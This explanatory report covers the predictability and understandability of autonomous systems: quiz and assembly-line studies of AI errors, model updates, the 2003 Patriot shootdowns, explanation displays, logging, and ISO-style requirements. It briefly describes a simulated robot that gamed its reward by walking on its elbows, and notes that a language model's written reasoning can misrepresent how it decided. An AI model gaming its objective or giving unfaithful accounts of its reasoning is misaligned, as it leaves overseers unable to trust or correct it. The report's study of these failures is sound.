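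Experts with quick feedback do better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, chose AI teammates that could answer questions on their own. A wrong answer could lose the team points and its turn. Teams could not check an answer first, but they could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after its AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, when the correct answer was Christ.

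Muting helped eight of the nine teams. Teams captured an estimated 79% of the points they could have gained by muting with perfect foresight. They paid most attention to an AI's recent accuracy, but also muted up to 30% more on topics where AI systems did badly, such as music. Their timing was poor, with 73% of mutings coming after the best moment and only 9% at it. Some lateness is unavoidable because people have to see mistakes before they can learn from them. Unlike most users of autonomous systems, though, these players found out within moments whether an answer was right.

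### Errors that people can learn

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of the pattern of a system's errors from the effect of their number. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game in which online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI assistant called Marvin. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so workers could learn when to distrust Marvin but not how to do the task. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead press a button that gave the correct answer, for no gain or loss. Each version of the game had 25 workers.

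In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong about every object of one kind, such as small circles, and right about everything else. The researchers call the line between the two the error boundary. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. This worker made most of their wrong decisions before round 45, and after that understood that colour was irrelevant. Workers earned less when the boundary had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and generally less when the objects had more visible features.

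The researchers then made the errors less regular. When Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects inside the boundary, but still never outside it, workers improved with practice until nearly all made the best choice. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, only about half of the workers made the best choice, and practice hardly helped.

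Part of this effect may come from the payments. When Marvin was wrong 15% of the time outside the boundary, accepting its advice there earned workers an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so they had less to gain by learning the pattern, and they sometimes lost 16 cents for making the right choice. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spammers. The experiment is still good evidence that scattered errors make an assistant less useful, but it doesn't separate the effect of confusion from that of weaker incentives.

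This older experiment used a made-up assistant and a task that nobody could do unaided. In a later study with a more realistic task, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Each person saw one, three or five of these fail, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

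The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because such failures are more surprising. The researchers suggest that both patterns were equally easy to notice, and that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if it is clear. That fits the 2019 result, but this experiment did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper published in July, notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors.

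### Updates that move the errors

An update can invalidate what users have learned about where a system fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program's predictions for elderly patients. The developer replaces the program with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but now makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If the doctor still trusts its predictions for them, he or she may treat some of them wrongly.

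They tested this with Marvin, whose advice was correct 80% of the time at the start of the game. A worker who always accepted the advice would break even, since in every 100 rounds 80 correct answers would earn 4 cents each and 20 wrong ones would lose 16 cents each. A worker who had learned the boundary perfectly would earn 3.2 cents a round. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%.

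If the remaining errors all lie inside the old boundary, the trained worker still earns at least 3.2 cents a round, and 3.4 after noticing the improvement. In the worst case, all the errors move to objects the worker has learned to accept. Of every 100 objects, the worker then accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 0.2 cents a round. The better accuracy therefore adds at most 0.2 cents a round, while the moved errors can cost the worker 3 cents a round.

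The results of the experiment largely matched this arithmetic. Workers whose Marvin improved without making new kinds of errors earned more than workers whose Marvin never changed, while those whose Marvin improved but made new kinds of errors earned less, because they had to learn the boundary again. In a longer game they might have made up the lost earnings, but only at a fifth of a cent a round.

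Bansal and colleagues also measured how many of a program's correct answers stay correct after an update. They trained programs on 200 examples to predict reoffending, loan defaults or deaths in hospital, and then trained new versions on 5,000. The new versions performed better overall, but preserved only 40% to 76% of the answers the old ones had got right. Penalising new errors during training raised this share, and the first increases came with little loss of performance.

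Current language models still change in this way. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of small, openly available models. In the five pairs it focuses on, the newer model was 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate on average. Yet on one set of programming problems, the newer models failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the older ones had solved. One update changed the answer to "What is the loudest animal on Earth?" from the blue whale to the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would identify such cases and found none that worked for every task and update. They did not study users, and the models they tested had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the exact rates may not carry over.

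*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyses five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In a chess study, the quality of the AI's advice dropped suddenly partway through, and players' results fell sharply, then partly recovered as they adapted. This tests only part of the 2019 claim, because the advice simply got worse rather than improving while introducing new errors. In a study of judgements about art, the people who best resisted bad advice also tended to gain less from good advice. Telling users to be more suspicious after an update would therefore risk reducing what they gain from good advice.

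Users may not know that an update has changed a system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that when people can't see how an update has altered a system's reasoning, they take longer to correct their mental models and make avoidable errors in the meantime. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one experiment in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update made it worse, and another in which telling users about an update helped repair their trust after failures. An update that reaches a whole fleet within two weeks, as Waymo's did in June 2026, can make everyone's experience of those cars out of date at almost the same time.

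### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its maker, Raytheon, describes it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in more crowded skies, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

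During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet, which the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radar. Commanders then wanted a second check before any further shot. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire.

Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the system was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired an interceptor. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F-18, which the interceptor destroyed.

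The shot followed from a simple, fixed rule, so anyone who kept in mind that the units were in automatic mode, and what that meant for a ready launcher, could have predicted it. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. It was much harder to predict what the missile would hit, because the operators were responding to a target that didn't exist. An Army board found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

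Training had taught Patriot crews to trust the system without question. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had made the Army complacent, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. He counts 11 engagements in 2003, two of them against friendly aircraft. The Army now teaches crews that the system can be wrong and how to check its classifications, although Hawley thinks the training is still too short.

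Hawley, a participant whose warnings went unheeded, puts most weight on training and trust. *Machine Failing* (2024), whose four cases include the Patriot shootdowns, instead emphasises flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. Americans for Responsible Innovation's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise treats brittle and opaque weapons as a design problem rather than an operator's problem. It calls for certification before purchase to show where a system can be trusted and where it is most likely to fail. These explanations are compatible, and Hawley also criticises the design, which gave crews few ways to influence an engagement once the system was in automatic mode. Better training would have helped the officer remember the rule, and a better design might have asked for confirmation before firing.

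### Limits on task, place and time

People can make a system more predictable by restricting where and how they use it, without changing the system itself. The ICRC recommends limits on the task, the surroundings, the area and the length of time for which a system operates on its own. A system with a narrower task has fewer options, and in simpler surroundings it meets fewer situations. Over a shorter time, conditions are less likely to change after someone has checked them. For example, if there is a 5% chance each hour that rain will start on a dry evening, a delivery robot has about a 3% chance of meeting rain on a half-hour trip and a 34% chance on an eight-hour trip.

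Armed forces already make autonomous weapons more predictable by limiting how they use them. The ICRC cites a survey that found 49 existing weapon systems that can select and attack targets on their own. Most defend ships, bases or territory against incoming projectiles, in places with few civilians. Crews switch on the autonomous mode for limited periods and can nearly always intervene. Landmines operate without time limits or supervision, which is much of the reason their results are so unpredictable despite their simple mechanism.

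The usual objection is that limits make a system less useful, as happened with Patriot. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made their behaviour very predictable. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. Despite his criticisms, Hawley supports highly automated defence against large salvos of missiles, which would overwhelm human operators. Scharre also wants militaries to weigh the risks of autonomy against its usefulness and the disadvantages of keeping a human involved.

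A limit on a system's use loses less useful work when it closely matches the pattern of failures. Keeping the delivery robot in on wet nights avoids most of its failures and loses little working time in an ordinary year, but no such rule would help the owner of a robot that fails at random. Limits work best for systems whose failures follow a pattern that people can recognise in advance. For other systems, limits mainly reduce how often the system runs and how much harm it can do.

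### Does a capable system have to surprise its user?

Some people object that predictability is the wrong requirement for a capable system, because a user who could foresee its every move could have made those moves without it. A chess program whose owner could predict every move would play no better than its owner, and a delivery robot is useful partly because it finds routes that nobody gave it.

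The objection is right about individual actions, but users can often predict what matters without predicting those. Most people don't know what a calculator will display when they multiply two large numbers, but they know the answer will be correct. Anthis and colleagues similarly point out that people rely on calculators without hesitation, although calculators' abilities are nothing like a person's. The workers in the assembly-line game also couldn't tell whether an object was defective, but they did well when they could predict whether Marvin would be right.

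The cases are harder when the way a system reaches its goal matters as much as the goal. The ICRC compares a system that learns by trial and error to a drop of water landing on an unfamiliar mountain. An observer can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not its route or what will happen on the way. The ICRC also describes a simulated six-legged robot whose designers rewarded it for walking with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. It learned to flip over and walk on its elbows. This was harmless in a simulation, but a delivery robot that found an equally unexpected way to save time might cut through a playground.

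A user who can't predict exactly what such a system will do still needs to be able to rule some actions out. The owner of the delivery robot can let it choose its own route but require it to stay out of playgrounds and to enter a road only when there is a sufficient gap in traffic. Such requirements cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. When the system does something nobody anticipated, the user has to judge on the spot whether it has found a better way or made a mistake.

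## What does understandability add?

People need to know why a system took an unexpected action to judge whether it was an improvement or a mistake. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a crossing, waits, turns round and goes home with the parcel. Its owner wants to know whether to send it out again, a technician whether a part has failed, and a programmer which step in the software went wrong. "The lens was wet" may be enough for the owner, but the programmer needs a log file that the owner couldn't read.

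Whether a system is understandable therefore depends on the person and their role. A system is understandable to someone if they can answer the questions their role raises, with the information and time they have. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) likewise defines a black box as a system whose workings are opaque to the observer, and gives two possible causes: the makers keep the workings secret, or the workings are too complex for any human to follow. Publishing the robot's software would remove only the first cause.

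### What people in different roles need to know

The Department of Defense lists operators, maintainers, engineers, programmers, managers, teammates, allies, commanders and testers among the people who may deal with an autonomous system. Its guidebook asks for interfaces that give each of them enough information to do their job, and asks testers to check that the interfaces work. It doesn't specify what counts as enough. For the delivery robot, the needs might look like this:

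| Role | Question | What would help | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Should I stop it now? | Its next move and the vehicles it has detected | Seconds |
| Courier working alongside it | Which of us takes the next parcel? | A light or a short message | Seconds |
| Manager or commander | Which jobs should it do tonight? | Its failure envelope and any current faults | Minutes |
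| Maintainer | Has a part failed? | Fault codes and the history of each part | Hours |
| Programmer | Which step produced the wrong action? | A full record of the internal steps | Days |
| Tester | What should the next trials vary? | The factors its choices depend on | Weeks |

No single display could serve all six. The guidebook's list also leaves out people who never chose to deal with the system, such as the driver who sees the robot waiting at the kerb.

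The reason for understanding a system may also differ between projects. Ward, writing for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, contrasts a project where people have to explain accidents afterwards, for legal reasons, with one where no accident is acceptable. The first project needs good records, while in the second people must be able to foresee what the system will do.

A recommendation that is clear to an analyst with time to study it may take a busy operator too long to understand. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe a hypothetical AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They based the example on an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency.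 Their analysis lists a recommendation that the controller cannot understand separately from one that takes too long to understand. Either could lead the controller to learn to ignore the assistant, or to follow its advice without understanding it.

### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Writers often use transparency, interpretability and explainability as synonyms for understandability, but it is useful to distinguish them. Transparency concerns what information is available, and to whom. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes the internal transparency that armed forces give their own operators from the external transparency they might offer other states or independent evaluators, which secrecy makes much rarer. Interpretability, in its usual technical sense, means that a person can follow the model's actual workings. Explainability means that someone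 can give a comprehensible account of how the system reaches its decisions, without reproducing every calculation. Usage varies, and Marijan distinguishes interpretability from explainability slightly differently. Understandability concerns whether the person ends up understanding the system. Publishing a million lines of code makes a robot transparent, but it doesn't enable the owner to understand why the robot came home.

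*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes two options for designers. They can use a model simple enough for people to read, so that the user can in theory see exactly what it is doing. Or they can use whichever technique performs best and build a second, simpler model to explain it, but the explanation will inevitably differ from how the system really works.

For example, engineers might record thousands of decisions by the robot's neural network and fit a short rule to them, such as "go if the gap is at least eight seconds and no bus is in sight". A rule that matches the network's choice at 97% of crossings is a useful summary, but it is wrong about the other 3%, which may well be the unusual cases that led someone to ask for an explanation. Marijan cites critics who say such methods provide an "ersatz understanding".

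An explanation can also be accurate but unhelpful. "It stops when the road is unsafe" covers every case but is too vague to predict any particular stop. "It stopped at 6.42 p.m. because a drop of water covered the left edge of the image" is exact, but it does little to help the owner predict future stops. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes this as a balance between completeness and soundness, and the right balance again depends on the observer.

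### Understood but unpredictable, and the reverse

Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, sums up a widely held view that an AI system should do what people expect, and do it for reasons they can understand. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

A system can be easy to understand but hard to predict. If a robot chooses among six routes by rolling a die, the mechanism is simple, but nobody can guess the route more than one time in six. People can also predict a system they don't understand. Suppose a robot is run by a neural network that no one can interpret, and in 10,000 trials on dry afternoons it has let the bus go first 9,990 times. Anyone who has seen these results can predict what it will do on the next dry afternoon and be right about 99.9% of the time, without knowing why it does so.

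A little notation shows where the uncertainty lies. If a is an action and s is a situation the system might meet, then

P(a) = Σ P(a | s) P(s)

where the sum runs over all situations. With the die, the uncertainty is in P(a | s), because even someone who knows the situation exactly can't tell which route the robot will take. In other cases, it is in P(s). Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. It may be exceptionally reliable, but its operators can't know what it will do inside because they don't know what is in there.

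In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. He thinks the useful question is whether people can predict what the system will do in a given situation. That seems right for judging whether the drone works properly, but its operators still have to cope with not knowing where it will turn up.

Understanding a system adds most in situations where nobody has measured P(a | s). We can't estimate P(a | s) for snow from the 10,000 dry afternoons, but someone who knows that the network recognises buses by their colour could at least guess that it will have trouble recognising a bus covered in snow.

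*UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a summary of Holland Michel's study, lists five recommendations, including a common vocabulary, standard measures for grading both properties, and research into how much of each a given use requires. The gaps in the standard lists of ilities suggest that much of this work remains to be done.

### Tracing a bad action to its cause

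Programmers need the most detailed understanding because they have to decide what to repair. Sparrow and colleagues call this diagnosis, and describe how programmers can use records of a system's internal states to distinguish faults that look identical from outside.

Suppose the delivery robot rolls out in front of a car that is 60 metres away and moving at 15 metres per second, so the car will arrive in four seconds. The robot's rule is to go only if it has at least eight. Its log might contain any of these entries:

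| Recorded step | Faulty perception | Faulty reasoning | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects detected | Street lamp at 60 m | Car at 60 m | Car at 60 m |
| Predicted arrival | None | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Action selected | Go | Go | Go, because the parcel is late |

An engineer would work through the log in order:

1. Check the raw sensor data. If the headlights never registered on the camera, the fault is in the hardware and the software may be blameless.
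2. Compare the objects in the world model with what was really there. A street lamp in place of a car means that perception failed.
3. If the objects are right, compare the predictions with what happened next. An arrival time of eight seconds instead of four points to the reasoning.
4. If the predictions are right too, compare the action with the robot's priorities. Going with four seconds to spare is a poor choice by a system that knew enough to make a good one.
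5. If every step worked as designed, ask whether the world model lacked something it needed, such as the state of the road surface.

This finds the faulty step but not the reason for the fault. The engineer still has to find out whether someone wrote the code wrongly, chose an unsuitable algorithm or trained it on the wrong examples. Sparrow and colleagues imagine an image classifier whose training pictures of cats show only house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly with cougars, even though there is no error in its code or design.

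The second step is hard because a machine's world model is usually very different from a person's, so engineers have to translate it before they can compare it with reality. They also need to know what a correct world model would contain, which depends on the mission. For example, the robot can safely ignore the make of an approaching car but not its speed.

A failure can involve more than one step. Uber's records from the Tempe crash point to faults in all three. The system kept changing its label for the pedestrian (perception), predicted her path badly (reasoning), and waited through a built-in delay before braking (selection). Removing the delay alone would still have left the car too little room to stop.

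Diagnosis also shows whether a repair is possible. Sparrow and colleagues use the example of a Doppler radar, which detects objects by their movement. If it misses fast vehicles, something is broken, because they stand out from the background. If it misses slow ones, engineers can lower the detection threshold, but wind will then set off more false alarms. Some stationary targets look exactly like their background, and there may be no available design that can detect them. Sparrow and colleagues discuss Tesla's collisions with parked fire engines as a related case. Tesla's driver-assistance system ignored radar returns from stationary objects to avoid constant false alarms, and left those objects to the driver. A search for a bug would probably have found none, and the remedy had to include giving the driver a job that people can do reliably.

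When a person and a machine work together, the record has to cover both. If an operator misses a threat, the radar may not have detected it, or the software may have misclassified it, determined that no alert was needed, or chosen an ineffective alert. It is also possible that the alert worked but the operator looked away.

### What it costs to record a machine's reasoning

Engineers build tools into the system that record its sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps leading to each decision, during both testing and use. The Department of Defense calls this cognitive instrumentation. Analysts then turn the data into displays that highlight uncertainty or possible bias. Testers can also change one thing in a scenario, such as the position of a street lamp, and see which internal steps change.

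The guidebook lists the drawbacks as extra complexity, specialist engineering, and more data than people can easily handle, but gives no figures. A rough calculation for the delivery robot shows how much data there could be. If it has four cameras that each take ten pictures a second, at 2 megabytes a picture, an hour of raw images takes up 288 gigabytes. Logging only the objects in its world model, with 20 objects at 100 bytes each, updated ten times a second, takes up 72 megabytes an hour, or 4,000 times less. But the smaller log would record only "street lamp at 60 metres", without the picture needed to see that the object was a car.

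One compromise is to keep the images from the 30 seconds before anything goes wrong, which takes only 2.4 gigabytes. This works after a collision, which a simple shock sensor can detect. It works less well for near misses, because nothing triggers a robot that mistook a car for a lamp to save the images, and they may be gone by the time the driver complains. Sparrow and colleagues add that limits on space, weight and power will sometimes restrict the instruments themselves.

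Some systems don't keep their steps separate enough to record in this way. The guidebook says that instruments may not be enough to make AI components understandable, and that engineers may also need explainable-AI tools. Engineers also can't always rely on what a system writes about itself, because a language model's written reasoning can be an incomplete record of how it reached its decision.

### Displays and explanations for operators

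While the robot is moving, its operator has to rely on the interface rather than a log. UNIDIR (2022) describes interfaces as the means by which operators monitor an autonomous weapon and, if necessary, override or deactivate it. Many researchers believe that a good interface should also show what the machine plans to do and why. For example, the US military's Autonomous Squad Member project developed a small robot that carries supplies for foot soldiers. The robot's display shows its plans, the reasons for them and their predicted results. It also shows what the robot has inferred about the soldiers' intentions, so that they can notice when an inference is wrong.

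Giving operators more information doesn't always help. Sparrow and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Barnes (2012) in which operators guided a convoy of robotic vehicles through a simulated environment. A planning program called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One version gave only the recommendation, a second added a reason, such as "dense fog observed", and a third also gave the age of the information, such as one hour. The operators and the program together performed most efficiently with the second version. With the third, the operators showed signs of information overload and relied on the program too much.

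That result is surprising because an operator needs to know the age of a fog report to spot stale advice. Perhaps the extra detail made the recommendation seem more carefully considered than it was. Sparrow and colleagues report the direction of the effect but not its size, and the experiment tested only one kind of extra information. The result is a reason to test each display on its users, but it doesn't show that brief displays are always better.

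Explanations can themselves also mislead. Wood describes an example from Rudin's work in which an image classifier was given a picture of a dog. One heat map highlighted the parts of the picture that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky. A second showed the evidence for a transverse flute, and the two maps looked almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing, although it did nothing to distinguish a right answer from an absurd one. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) similarly warns that a system that explains itself can be just as opaque in practice as one that doesn't.

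A hypothetical calculation shows why persuasive explanations are dangerous and why their effect is easy to miss. On wet nights, the delivery robot asks a remote supervisor to approve each crossing. Of 1,000 proposals, 980 are safe and 20 would cause a failure. With no explanation, the supervisor approves 90% of the safe proposals and 60% of the unsafe ones. A persuasive explanation raises these rates to 98% and 95%. With an informative explanation, which looks different when the robot has made a mistake, the supervisor approves 95% of the safe proposals and 10% of the unsafe ones.

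| Explanation | Safe crossings approved | Unsafe crossings approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 882 | 12 | 890 |
| Persuasive | 960 | 19 | 961 |
| Informative | 931 | 2 | 949 |

The persuasive explanation makes the supervisor approve nearly everything. Because most proposals are safe, this produces the most correct decisions, but it also produces the most failures. An experiment that measured only overall accuracy, or how much people trusted the robot, would favour the persuasive explanation. Experimenters therefore need to report how often people accept wrong advice separately from how often they accept right advice.

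*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* recommends interactive explanations, which let users ask further questions until they are satisfied. A supervisor could ask what the robot would do if the light at 60 metres were moving. But this takes time, and a satisfied user can still be wrong.

### Machines that report their own limits

A machine may be more useful if it warns people when it is likely to do badly than if it explains each action. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning program. According to Field (2019), the agency complained that autonomous systems can't tell people in real time when a change in weather or light affects how well they work. Jiangying Zhou, the program's manager, wanted machines to report that they do well in some conditions but have little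 experience of others.

This means the machine has a record of the conditions under which it is likely to fail, and of those where its failure rate is unknown. A delivery robot with such a record could warn its owner as soon as it starts to rain. The Department of Defense now counts a system's ability to report problems it can't handle as one of the properties that make it trustworthy.

The value of these warnings depends on how well they predict failures. Suppose the robot attempts 10,000 crossings on wet nights, would fail at 200 of them without help, and asks for help at 1,000. If those 1,000 include 160 of the failures and a person prevents them all, 40 failures remain in the other 9,000 crossings. That is 1 in 225 instead of 1 in 50, but still above the limit of 1 in 500. If the warnings are unrelated to the failures, the 1,000 crossings include only about 20 of them, and the robot still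 fails at 1 in 50 of the rest.

Warnings about conditions are probably easier to get right than warnings about individual mistakes. A rain sensor can detect rain independently of the vision software, but software that has mistaken a car for a street lamp registers an empty road and has no evidence of its error. The quiz AI that answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence had the same problem. Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that even the edge of the operational design domain may be hard for a system to detect, and suggest leaving a safety margin around the conditions the system is likely to meet.

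### Is good performance enough?

Wood argues that people who use a military system mostly don't need to know why it acts as it does. Soldiers who fire a missile that homes in on radar need to know when it will work and when it won't, and they can learn this in training without becoming engineers. If a system operates out of contact, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. Explanations given beforehand would have to cover so many possible situations that they would be either too long to use or incomplete. Wood also fears that commanders who see fluent explanations will think anyone can operate the system and will cut training time. He compares such systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn to predict them without fully knowing what goes on in their heads.

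He still thinks explanations are valuable to designers and to people who investigate unwanted behaviour. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) agrees that failures are harder to diagnose without them, but gives more weight to users. It argues that commanders may be unable or unwilling to trust advice whose basis nobody can explain.

Wood's argument is convincing for users in familiar conditions. But it assumes someone has already found out when the system works, and good results alone may not show that. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* asks whether acceptable test results can justify using a system that may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons.

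Suppose the delivery robot has learned to treat a road with no moving lights as empty. It makes 5,000 test crossings at night, meets one vehicle at each, and never fails, because every vehicle has its lights on. If one vehicle in 10,000 is unlit, the robot has about a 61% chance of meeting none in 5,000 crossings, but it would still roll out in front of the first unlit cyclist it met. A tester who saw that its world model contained only lights could predict this failure before it happened.

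The tester's explanation might be wrong, and it could do harm if everyone believed it and stopped investigating. The tester should check it by sending an unlit dummy vehicle down a closed road, because correctly predicting a new case is much better evidence for an explanation than sounding plausible.

People don't need to understand a system that performs well if it is used in situations close to those already tried, its mistakes do little harm or are easy to notice, and nobody needs to change it. Most people's use of calculators meets these conditions, but driving autonomously on freeways with constantly changing roadworks does not. When Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes again after a software repair, its engineers had to find out why, and they could not learn the cause from a low overall crash rate.

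## How are these properties written as requirements?

If a city's contract for pavement delivery robots said only that "the robot shall be predictable", nobody could test whether a robot met the requirement. The requirement doesn't specify who must be able to predict the robot's behaviour, what they must predict, how far ahead, or how often they may be wrong. The robot's programmers can predict its next move from its log, for example, but a cyclist who has never seen one can't. In a court case, the city and the maker could each produce honest test results that supported its side.

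A testable requirement answers these questions in advance. It has six parts, which the table fills in for predictability.

| Part | Question | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | What happens to the system? | It stops at a kerb with a vehicle in view |
| Conditions | Where and when? | Dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights, each tested separately |
| Required response | What must happen next? | A trained operator predicts whether it will go or wait in the next five seconds |
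| Measure | What do testers count? | The share of correct predictions |
| Limit | How good is good enough? | At least 90% in each condition |
| Confidence level | How sure must testers be? | 95% |

Without a confidence level, a maker could run ten trials, succeed in nine and claim that the robot passed. With a 95% confidence level, a robot that falls just short of the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck.

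### One requirement for each property

A full reliability requirement for the robot might read: "When the robot crosses a road, it shall not collide with a vehicle or make a driver brake hard or swerve. In each of the four conditions, it shall fail at no more than 1 crossing in 500, with 95% confidence." To verify this, testers would need about 1,500 consecutive crossings without a failure in each condition, or more if some fail. They would also need roadside cameras, because a robot that mistakes a car for a street lamp will not log a near miss.

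The limit applies "in each of the four conditions", so the robot would fail this requirement because of wet nights. It would comfortably pass if the same limit applied to its average over an ordinary year.

For predictability, the table's entries combine into this requirement: "When the robot has stopped at a kerb with a vehicle in view, operators with one hour's training shall correctly predict whether it will go or wait in the next five seconds. They shall be right at least 90% of the time in each condition, with 95% confidence." Testers could show operators recordings that end just before the robot acts. With 300 independent answers in each condition, about 280 would have to be correct. Half the recordings should show the robot going and half waiting. If the robot waited in 92% of them, an operator could score 92% by always answering "wait", without understanding the robot. Ten operators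 answering 30 questions each would be weaker evidence than 300 operators answering one each, because one careless operator could spoil 30 answers.

Understandability needs a separate requirement for each role. One for programmers might read: "Given the log of a failed crossing in any of the four conditions, a programmer with the standard training shall identify the faulty step within two hours. Programmers shall succeed in at least 80% of cases, with 95% confidence." To check the programmers' answers, testers need to know which step was faulty. They can plant faults themselves, for instance by making the software underestimate speeds, and give the logs to programmers who don't know what was changed. If the testers plant 60 faults, the programmers must find at least 54 to meet the requirement. This is good evidence only if the planted faults resemble real ones.

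### Specifying the operational design domain

All three requirements refer to conditions, which need precise definitions because "wet" could mean drizzle or a flood. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a vocabulary and format for describing the operational design domain of an automated road vehicle. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists this edition as current. The standard doesn't cover pavement robots, but their makers could use the same method.

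The vocabulary has three main branches. Scenery covers things with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself. Each branch divides into finer attributes, and a definition that lists a broad attribute includes everything beneath it. For example, a domain that includes "rain" also includes downpours. If a vehicle can cope only with light rain, its definition needs to specify rain below 2.5 millimetres an hour.

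The same rule applies to places. Everything inside a named zone is in the domain unless the author explicitly excludes it, so a company that lists a city's freeways also accepts their roadworks. This gap between specifying a road and specifying what may be on it caused problems for Waymo's cars.

Authors can also make one attribute depend on another. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 kilometres an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. They can add time limits too, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain. For the delivery robot, a short definition might be:

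- Include pavements and road crossings in the mapped district, where the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour or less.
- Exclude roadworks, playgrounds and any snow.
- In daylight, include rain below 2.5 millimetres an hour.
- At night, include dry weather only.

The last line excludes wet nights, which brings the domain inside the robot's failure envelope. An engineer could measure every boundary except "night", which needs to be defined by a light level or a time.

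The standard distinguishes this domain from the target operational domain, the conditions the system will face where its owner deploys it. A city council might describe those conditions in its call for bids, and the maker would compare them with what its robot can do. If the city has wet nights and the robot's domain doesn't include them, the council and the maker have to agree in advance what the robot will do when it rains after dark. According to ISO, no practical definition will cover everything that can occur in the real world, so every system needs a planned response to leaving its domain.

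### Detecting the edge

A system has to compare its domain definition with current conditions in near real time to know whether it is still inside its domain. ISO requires attributes to be defined in a way that makes this comparison possible, so each one needs a sensor, a data feed or a person to monitor it. If a robot has no thermometer, for example, excluding ice from its domain doesn't make it safer, because it will drive onto the ice without detecting the change. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may do the monitoring instead.

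The system also has to predict the edge early enough to act. If the robot is half a mile from home on a dry night and travels at 1.5 metres a second, it needs nine minutes to get back. A rain sensor on its lid gives no advance warning, so the robot would also need a weather forecast or somewhere closer to wait.

The standard gives the designer three options for what the system does when an exit is imminent. The system can bring itself to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable state such as being parked off the road. It can ask a person to take over, if one is ready. Or it can continue in a degraded mode, as the robot would if it stayed on the pavement and crossed no roads.

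A boundary that is too sharp also causes problems. If rainfall hovers around 2.5 millimetres an hour, the robot might stop and restart every few seconds. To prevent this, the designer could have it stop at 2.5 millimetres an hour and restart only after rainfall has stayed below 2 for ten minutes.

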